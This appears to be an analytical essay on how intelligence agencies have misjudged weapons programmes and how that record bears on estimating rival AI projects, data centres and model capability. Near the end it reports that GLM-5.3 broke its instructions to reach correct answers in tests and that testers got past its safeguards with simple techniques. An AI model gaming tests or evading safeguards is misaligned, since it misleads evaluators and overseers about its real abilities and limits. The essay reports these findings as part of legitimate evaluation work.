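Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that the analysts had reasons for their view. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors before, and kept obstructing them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear effort was much bigger than Western agencies had realised. Analysts who remembered this did not want to be fooled again, so when they found little evidence, they tended to put this down to Iraqi concealment. The same reasoning had sustained belief in the missile gap. Bollfrass adds that Saddam was probably being vague on purpose to deter Iran, a bluff that Western analysts believed.

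Some of the evidence was poor. The claim about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The claim that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme relied on aluminium tubes it had tried to import, which most agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew centrifuges best, correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. The estimate recorded their dissent, along with a broader one from the State Department's intelligence bureau.

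Montgomery and Mount's main explanation, policy, is hard to test here. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no case of officials pressuring analysts to change a judgement. But President Bush had not authorised it to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and analysts did not need a direct order to know what their government believed. A survey in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) suggests another possible contributor. It found that national security officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted untrue claims.

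### The German bomb project

By the end of the Second World War, American intelligence had correctly concluded that Germany was well behind in the race for an atomic bomb, according to *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*.

Houghton asks why the United States failed to judge the Soviet atomic programme five years after succeeding with Germany's. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, he attributes the failure to organisation, because Groves had controlled the whole effort against Germany and nobody had comparable authority over atomic intelligence after the war. This may be part of the reason, but the Americans also had far better access to Germany than to the Soviet Union, where they could not enter laboratories and read the files. A scientific mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe,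 and in November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the German physicists had achieved.

The accurate estimate also came late. Fear of a German lead had helped to start the Manhattan Project, and by the time Alsos dispelled that fear, the American bomb was less than a year from completion. For most of the war, the United States planned around a German threat that was much smaller than it supposed.

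### Which errors recur

An agency can be wrong about whether a programme exists, when it will succeed, how large it is, or what the rival means to do with it.

| Programme | Existence | Timing | Scale | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, to 1945 | Known | Feared too early, then corrected | Overestimated until late 1944 | Known |
| Soviet bomb, to 1949 | Known | Expected up to four years too late | Poorly known | Known |
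| Soviet biological weapons, to 1989 | Suspected | Little idea of progress | Greatly underestimated | Doubted by some |
| Indian tests, 1998 | Capability known since 1974 | Missed | Roughly known | Misjudged |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Wrongly affirmed | Wrong, since no programme was running | Imagined | Partly right about long-term hopes |

Agencies most often misjudge timing, and they err in both directions. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, but in October 1964 they wrote that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, roughly two decades too soon. According to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, the agencies "saw it coming, but got the timing wrong" with North Korea. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year warning was also wrong about timing.

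Agencies have also consistently struggled to judge intent. Bollfrass found that British, American and West German analysts usually described a country's current nuclear capabilities accurately, and did so better as they learned more about its facilities. They admitted ignorance far more often about what its government wanted. Collecting more intelligence on that question did not reliably help, and sometimes the government itself had not decided.

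Mistakes about whether a programme exists seem to be rarer, though they do the most damage to a state's plans. One small example is the uranium enrichment plant that Argentina began building in 1978 at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. About a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project, and British and West German reports never mentioned it before Argentina announced it in November 1983. The CIA later claimed to have known of the site since 1981, but had left it out of its earlier assessments. A former Argentine official told historians that an American diplomat had asked to inspect the site because of satellite photographs, and that his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a fake tour. Bollfrass thinks Argentina probably never meant to build a bomb. Its leaders wanted nuclear independence, but the plant they hid looked exactly like the start of a weapons programme.

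### A lopsided sample

All these scores rest on the cases that historians happen to know about. Bollfrass notes that parliamentary inquiries and journalists expose failures but seldom ordinary competence. A correct warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it, as when India did not test after the American warning of 1995. Montgomery and Mount's choice of countries also makes the agencies look worse, because it leaves out the many states that never sought the bomb and that analysts rightly ignored.

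The opposite bias gets less attention. Studies cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered, so they can overstate how often agencies succeed. If historians know of ten secret programmes and agencies found eight of them in time, the detection rate appears to be 80 percent. If another five were never discovered, the true rate is 8 out of 15, or 53 percent. The Soviet biological programme might also have stayed secret if the Soviet Union had lasted and Pasechnik had not defected.

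Agencies could at least publish better figures on the accuracy of their own forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that American agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates have been, although doing so would be feasible and useful. Long before that, the CIA estimator Abbot Smith wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that his training classes always asked him how accurate the estimates had been, and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

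### Reading the record for AI

Big industrial weapons projects tend to be easier to find than small, disguised ones, but they also give analysts more to misinterpret. No agency overlooked the Soviet atomic project as a whole, while Argentina kept a modest plant secret for five years. But the Soviet biological programme was enormous and stayed largely hidden because it looked like a drug industry. Bollfrass found that analysts judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, especially those that also produced electricity.

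AI programmes share features with both nuclear and biological weapons programmes. A frontier project needs conspicuous buildings, as a nuclear one does, but the same buildings can serve both commercial customers and a defence ministry. The work that would matter most to a rival, such as training an existing model to attack software, might take up a small part of one site. An agency could know the site well and still be as ignorant of that work as American analysts were of Biopreparat's.

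Agencies' estimates of nuclear programmes were most accurate on capability, but that accuracy may not carry over to AI. Analysts who know a reactor's size and how it operates can calculate roughly how much plutonium it can make. They have no equally reliable way to infer a model's ability from the data centre where it was trained. Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, as Pakistan's did, and more accurate where international inspectors were present. China's AI developers have bought many of their chips abroad, some through smugglers, and no international inspectors visit data centres in China or the United States.

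Analysts will also be tempted to estimate a rival's progress from their own country's experience, as Hillenkoetter did. This method made the Soviet bomb look further off than it was because the Soviet Union had stolen a design, and it misled people about DeepSeek because the company's engineers had found a cheaper way to build its models. Chinese analysts would make the same mistake if they assumed that American developers face Chinese constraints, such as a shortage of chips.

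Errors of timing matter more when the race is close. Hillenkoetter's earliest date, the more accurate of his two, was wrong by ten months. The best open Chinese models are now only a few months behind the best public American ones, so an agency that made a ten-month error could name the wrong country as the leader.

AI analysts can discover their mistakes sooner than nuclear analysts could. Miller believes the American agencies improved between 1958 and 1960 because they found out that they had been wrong, but nuclear analysts might wait ten years for such a lesson. AI developers release new models every few months, so an agency that recorded a prediction of how good the next Chinese or American model would be could check it soon afterwards. It would still learn nothing directly about models that are never released.

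## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

Agencies cannot test a model that its developer never releases, but they may be able to find the data centre that trained it. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and almost all the electricity they use becomes heat that the building must remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the best public guide to finding and measuring such buildings, explains how the research group compiles its open database of large AI data centres from commercial satellite photographs and public documents. An agency with its own satellites should do at least as well.

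### From coolers to chips

The search usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a rumour that narrows the location to a town or county. The researchers then look through satellite images for features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory:

- cooling units with large fans, on the roof or beside the building;
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel;
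- a substation, which brings in power from the grid (Chinese substations often sit inside a building, but the cables still show).

The coolers are the hardest of these to conceal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), because billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat without them. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper images, with pixels covering 30 centimetres or less, show individual fans.

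Documents and public statements also reveal much about a project. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for a data center's diesel generators, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, name the owner and include blueprints. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, so it can be used to estimate that demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites. Grid operators announce big new customers, and executives boast about their projects. But plans change, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends photographs as an independent check on permits and company statements.

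Epoch AI gets from a photograph to a number of chips in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooler, count the units and measure their fans. The specifications of hundreds of commercial products show how much heat a unit of that type and size can remove.
2. Add up the heat that all the units can remove, and divide by a small overhead for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the *IT power*, the power available to the computers themselves.
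3. Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for a giant cloud company such as Google, or by 1.4 for most others, to get the peak demand of the whole site.
4. Work out which chips the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. Divide the IT power by the power rating of one chip, plus an allowance for the rest of its server and the network.
5. Convert the chips to *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022, that would have the same peak performance.

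At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

The method isn't always that accurate. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. Where the researchers could check their results against another figure, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of it, but they had used some of those figures to tune the model. They think 80 percent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if they estimate 140 MW, the true figure is probably between 100 and 196 MW.

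Misidentifying the coolers can cause a larger error. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. The rest includes many sites, particularly those under 100 MW, that nobody has tried to conceal and that the researchers have not reached yet, so the gap doesn't measure how much a state could hide.

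### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. That left four buildings, whose coolers could support 286 MW of IT power.

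Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when fans move while the satellite is taking the picture. Water vapour hung over the towers of one building, and cars stood outside another. The fourth building looked finished but showed no sign of operating.

Photographs could not show how full the buildings were, so the researchers used a reported figure for the surrounding district, where about 76 percent of server racks were occupied. On this assumption, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three running buildings at 170 MW. From estimates of Huawei's production, Cottier and Bye inferred that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these come to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

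The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, but even the top estimate puts Horinger far below the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Evidence this rough is enough for an agency to say confidently which country has the biggest sites, but not whether a particular site has doubled its chips since last year.

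Horinger is also easy to find. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, the first building was running 20 months later, and in September 2026 the local government announced that another was complete. Huawei documents describe the servers. If Beijing had suppressed this information, analysts could still have counted the coolers, but they would have known less about the chips and might never have looked at that part of Inner Mongolia. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese site once they have found it, but weak evidence that they would find one the state wanted to hide.

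Even at a well-studied site, it can be unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in the same region has a capacity of 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger's, but describes the chips only as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Many American sites present the same uncertainty, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies under secret contracts. Chinese analysts otherwise have an easier job measuring American data centres, because local governments put permits online and most of the sites in Epoch AI's public database are in the United States.

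### How much power 100,000 chips need

Suppose a covert project has 100,000 chips, and each draws about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) once its share of the server and network is included. The project then needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

of IT power. Cooling and other building loads raise this to between about 170 and 195 MW.

An estimate of 1.4 kW per chip is about right for an H100. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or almost 1.3 kW per chip, and Epoch AI's 14 percent allowance for other computing equipment raises that to 1.45 kW. The estimate also fits Huawei's chips, since Horinger's 170 MW divided by its 113,000 chips is 1.5 kW each. Nvidia's newer B200 needs more. The chip alone uses up to 1.2 kW in the large GB200 system, and the full allowance for server and network equipment raises that to about 2.1 kW.

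A second comparison supports the Huawei figure. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system uses four times as much electricity. Each Ascend would therefore draw about three quarters as much power as a B200, or a little under 1.6 kW.

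Newer chips also do more work, so a planner who cares about computing rather than the number of chips gets a different ranking:

| Chip | IT power per chip | 100,000 chips | The same computing as 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 145 MW | 145 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 150 MW | about 200 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 kW | 210 MW | about 85 MW |

A secret Chinese project using Chinese chips would need more than twice the power of one using smuggled B200s, and correspondingly more cooling equipment.

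Epoch AI equates one gigawatt with the electricity use of a million American homes, so the example project would use as much as 170,000 to 195,000 homes. That is unremarkable for heavy industry. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a fairly small smelter, producing about 110,000 tonnes a year, draws 180 MW all year. A large smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which requires over 60 GW on average. An analyst searching only grid records for unusually large customers would find many smelters before the data centre.

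### Ways to hide, and what they cost

A state could hide a data centre's electricity use by taking over a factory's power supply. A closed aluminium smelter already has a substation, heavy cables and large sheds, and it would have drawn power around the clock, much as a busy data centre does. Reusing a factory can also save time. In 2024 the AI company xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis and had it running within months. But xAI needed far more electricity than the factory had used, so it brought in gas turbines, which environmental campaigners photographed from the air. A secret project would have to stay within the old factory's supply to avoid such signs. It would still need new coolers, and customers might notice that the smelter had stopped selling aluminium.

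*Building underground* hides the coolers' shape but not the heat. This makes a data centre harder to hide underground than a uranium enrichment plant, whose centrifuges use little power. To carry away 140 MW in water that warms by ten degrees Celsius, a buried site would have to pump more than three tonnes of water every second and then cool it somewhere. Digging also produces spoil and takes time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, if tunnelling adds a year to construction, the largest site's power will more than double during the delay.

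*Spreading the training over many sites* would keep each one small enough to overlook. Ten 14 MW sites would attract much less attention than one 140 MW site. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows this down. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

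Those figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for a state. Decentralised projects mostly work over ordinary internet connections, but a government could lay fast private cables between a few medium-sized sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres this way. Some work is also easy to divide between sites, such as running thousands of copies of a finished model to write software. Dispersal therefore mainly hampers large training runs, though every extra site also means more staff who could leak information.

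A developer that rents computing power abroad doesn't need to build data centres at home. As of May 2026, Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's B200-generation chips, and licences for the older H200 reportedly limited each customer to 75,000. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no such cap applied to using the chips remotely, and that outsiders did not know how much Chinese customers rented. This makes it harder to estimate what a company like ByteDance can train. Renting is a poor way to hide a military project, though, because the model's weights would be on a foreign company's machines, and that company could see how much computing power its customer was using and cut off access.

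Analysts who work from sales records miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Smuggling still leaves some paperwork. In *Covert Compute*, written for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government, trade and company records to trace likely routes through purchases by Chinese universities, re-export from Southeast Asia and the ownership of a firm that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

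Smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without the maker's support. They need as much power and cooling as legal ones, so smuggling hides the purchase but not the data centre. China cannot easily make up for a shortage with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own expected supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

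*Disguising the work inside an ordinary commercial data centre* looks like the most promising way to hide a project of moderate size. China had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). If the army took over 20,000 of Horinger's chips tomorrow, the fans and the car park would look the same as before. There would be no extra construction cost, and the chips would be available at once. But the project would displace paying customers, and the operator's engineers might work out what was happening.

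Such cover works less well as the project grows, because the project has to fit within the site, and a site of record size attracts attention from the start. For example, people familiar with DeepSeek's plans told reporters about a site of roughly 1 GW more than a year before it could open, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

### A suspicion about Beijing

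The Chinese armed forces are building a complex southwest of Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* gives the usual explanation that it will replace the army's existing command centre in the Western Hills. Joe Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it might also conceal a large data centre for developing AGI. The complex's official purpose would explain the guards. The Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

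Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, though he says his own check was preliminary and not a specialist's. He adds that a government committed to a covert AGI programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but the argument applies equally to any guarded building in China. The same reasoning led Team B to worry about submarine detectors it could not find.

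Everything Webster describes would also be there if the complex were only a command centre, since armies put command centres underground and guard them heavily. His observations are therefore weak evidence that it houses an AI project. He also compares the complex's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, but 92 acres is the floor area Meta originally announced, and the site covers more than 2,000 acres. The lake might even reveal a large project, since warm water from cooling could keep a patch free of ice in a Beijing winter.

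Stronger evidence would include new high-voltage lines with far more capacity than offices need, shipments of tens of thousands of chips, or AI engineers moving to the district. Until such evidence appears, an agency can reasonably check Beijing Military City, but the site is a poor basis for an estimate.

### How much a state could hide under an agreement

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to estimate how many chips would stay hidden under a deal to limit AI development. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and it presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The estimate matters because such a deal would be worth little if either side could hide a large stock of chips.

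Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes how inspectors would locate chips. Most are in giant data centres that are easy to find. Inspectors would find most of the rest through customer records from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and other suppliers. Together these methods would cover about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries would then move those chips to sites that the other could inspect, and station auditors in the chip factories to track new chips.

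In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and a covert Chinese project has around 500,000, or 0.25 percent. This is well below the 1.5 percent, or 3 million, that inspectors might fail to trace. It is also towards the small end of what the authors think China could divert, given a year to prepare and without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a middle estimate of about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection.

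They expect such a project to progress slowly. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to open AI research, giving it 200 times the computing power of the hidden project. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. If the hidden project had 2.8 million H100e, the ratio would be about 36. The result also depends on how many new methods leak to the hidden project. To limit this, the plan has both countries make progress mainly by adding chips, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but gains nothing from a rival's new data centre.

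The authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain. They think the two governments would very probably eventually find a project of 500,000 H100e, even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, but they are less sure of that.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two governments would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare.

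All these figures assume that both governments open their records and admit inspectors. An intelligence agency acting alone has neither kind of access. Washington can ask Nvidia where its chips went, but Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC will not hand over their customer lists. Without an agreement between the governments, finding an unexplained building would also give nobody the right to look inside it.

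A project using 500,000 H100e would be large today. It would equal about six Horingers and need roughly 1 GW of IT power if it ran on Huawei's current chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China, including what its companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100e out of some 20 million worldwide. The project would therefore use 18 percent of China's supply. If American companies control about three quarters of the world's AI computing, as Kahl estimated, an American project of the same size would use only about 3 percent of theirs. The United States could hide it more easily among ordinary commercial work, and Chinese analysts have more reason to worry about a hidden American project than most American writing acknowledges.

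Without inspections, analysts can try to estimate a country's hidden computing by subtracting what they can locate from the total it is thought to have. The estimate of China's total is too uncertain for this. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents, and that 3 million gap is six times the size of the covert project in the scenario. An agency could locate 1.8 million H100 equivalents and still not know whether China had another 3 million.

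## Whether capability can be judged from outside

Even if an agency finds all of a rival's data centres and correctly counts the chips in them, it won't know how good the rival's models are, because some developers build far more capable models than others with the same chips.

### From chips to a date

Researchers combine the two in a quantity called *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

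They set efficiency at 1 for a starting year, such as 2024. If a developer's methods need only a third of the computing that 2024 methods needed for the same result, its efficiency is 3, and its 100,000 chips do the work of 300,000.

An outsider who misjudges the efficiency will misdate the rival's progress. Say the agency's figure for efficiency is too low by a factor *k*. Its estimate of effective compute is then too low by the same factor, and it describes where the rival stood some time ago. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, that time is the *t* for which g^t = k, so

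t = ln k / ln g

A reasonable current value for *g* is about 10. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Fist's estimate that the cost of training to a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year supplies the other factor, and 2.5 × 4 = 10. Both figures describe the whole industry, so a single developer may be growing faster or slower. With *g* at 10, an agency that misjudges efficiency by a factor of 3 is wrong by about half a year:

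| Efficiency misjudged by a factor of | Error if g = 4 | Error if g = 10 | Error if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A factor of 3 is plausible. By Fist's figures, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a quarter of the computing that the usual trend would have predicted. An analyst who knew what chips the company had and trusted the trend would have judged the company to be about seven months further behind than it was.

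Errors in counting chips have the same effect. Estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, a difference of about seven months in the estimated date. The analyst also has to guess how much of the computing goes to training rather than to small experiments or serving customers. These errors may cancel out, but if efficiency is off by a factor of 3 and the training share by a factor of 2 in the same direction, *k* is 6 and the date is wrong by more than nine months.

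The same arithmetic gives a crude estimate for whole countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If progress depended only on chips, this sevenfold difference would put China about ten months behind. Tests of released models mostly suggest a shorter gap. Chinese companies rent computing abroad, several competing American developers divide the American total, and Chinese engineers may get more from each chip. A count of chips can't show how much each of these narrows the gap.

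Even if an agency knew a model's effective compute exactly, it would still be unsure what the model can do. Pruet and colleagues say that one of the open technical questions most important for security is how much computing and research it takes to reach key capability thresholds. For example, there is no established figure for how much effective compute a model needs before it can break into a power company's network. Agencies learn what a model can do by testing it, and they can test only the models they can get.

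### The gap between released models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka explains how to turn test scores into a lag in months. He used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose weights its developer keeps private, had matched or beaten it. The lag is the number of days between the two models.

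On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. Three months is therefore a fair summary of the lag, but the figure depends on the end date used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had been selling online access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

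All three numbers compare the same two models. The largest measures how dated the best open-weight model was on the day Raschka checked. The smallest is a better guide to how long China takes to catch up, though an agency would ideally know when each company first had its model working internally. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The lag between open and closed models is also not quite the same as the lag between China and the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a lag of about six months can exist within one country. The comparison works for China because its strongest known models are mostly open, but it would miss a better Chinese model that its developer had kept closed.

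Other groups get different answers. On Epoch AI's own index of general ability, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis that Epoch AI published in October, examined GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to compare GLM's previous version and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

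| Who measured | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
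| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Results in this form are more useful to a customer choosing a model than to a planner estimating how many months a rival is behind, because converting the gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same tasks rise.

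On 17 September 2026, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran their own tests. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and officials think Chinese models are dangerous, but its figure of five months falls within the British range.

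AISI returned to the question in December 2026 with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. It tested both models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Kimi did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, and neither finished the hardest range. AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since July, though it had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

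### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement is real, because a country can be close behind in general ability and further behind in one skill. The leaders recently jumped ahead in cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest improvements on long attacks that AISI had recorded. After such a jump, the followers' lag grows until they make a similar one.

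The result also depends on which model is counted as the leader. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Raschka's method leaves out models that the public can't use, while a government institute with special access can include them. The longer the best American models stay in limited release, the more the two methods' results will diverge.

Even one firm's tests can conflict. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's other general index, Kimi scored 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. An official could have cited one index to report that China had nearly caught up, and a colleague could have cited the other to report a three-month lead.

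Older tests tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are. If every developer's models score near the top, a test no longer shows who is ahead. In a history of open models, SemiAnalysis used a different set of tests for each period and scored every model against the period's best. By that standard, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, which the older tests were not designed to measure.

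Some tests are also badly made. In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff reviewed a batch of benchmarks. They verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The difference between public and private benchmarks points to another problem. Developers train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include a public test's questions and answers. They can also deliberately write thousands of practice questions in the same style. Imagine a model that would honestly get 60 percent of a test right but has seen the answers to a fifth of the questions. It scores

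20 + (0.6 × 80) = 68 percent

If the best models gain two percentage points a month on this test, the extra eight points make the model look four months more advanced than it is. *How far behind are open models?* also reports a lag that differs by about four months between public and private benchmarks. These results suggest treating a lag calculated from public tests as a minimum. They don't prove that Chinese developers train on test questions more than American developers do, because the private benchmarks may also have covered harder skills.

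Models can also find their own shortcuts. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions to get results. A tester who checks only the final answer would credit the model with a skill it may not have.

In *distillation*, a developer puts large numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own on the answers. The resulting model may do very well on the kinds of question its makers asked and noticeably worse on others, so its benchmark scores can overstate its general ability. Distillation also distorts estimates of how fast a rival can move. A company that learns from an American model can follow it closely with little computing, but if it loses access to that model, or if the Americans stop releasing their best ones, it has to make further advances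 on its own. A three-month lag behind a public model therefore doesn't show that the follower could have reached the same level alone in three more months. Analysts in Beijing may overrate their own companies for the same reason.

An American tester has one advantage over a Chinese one, because the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has weaker safeguards than protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, and the same techniques failed against the Claude models. Someone testing GLM-5.3 can therefore see most of what it can do in a cyberattack. A Chinese agency that opened an account with an American company would get refusals, and might wrongly conclude that the model was incapable of what it had refused to do.

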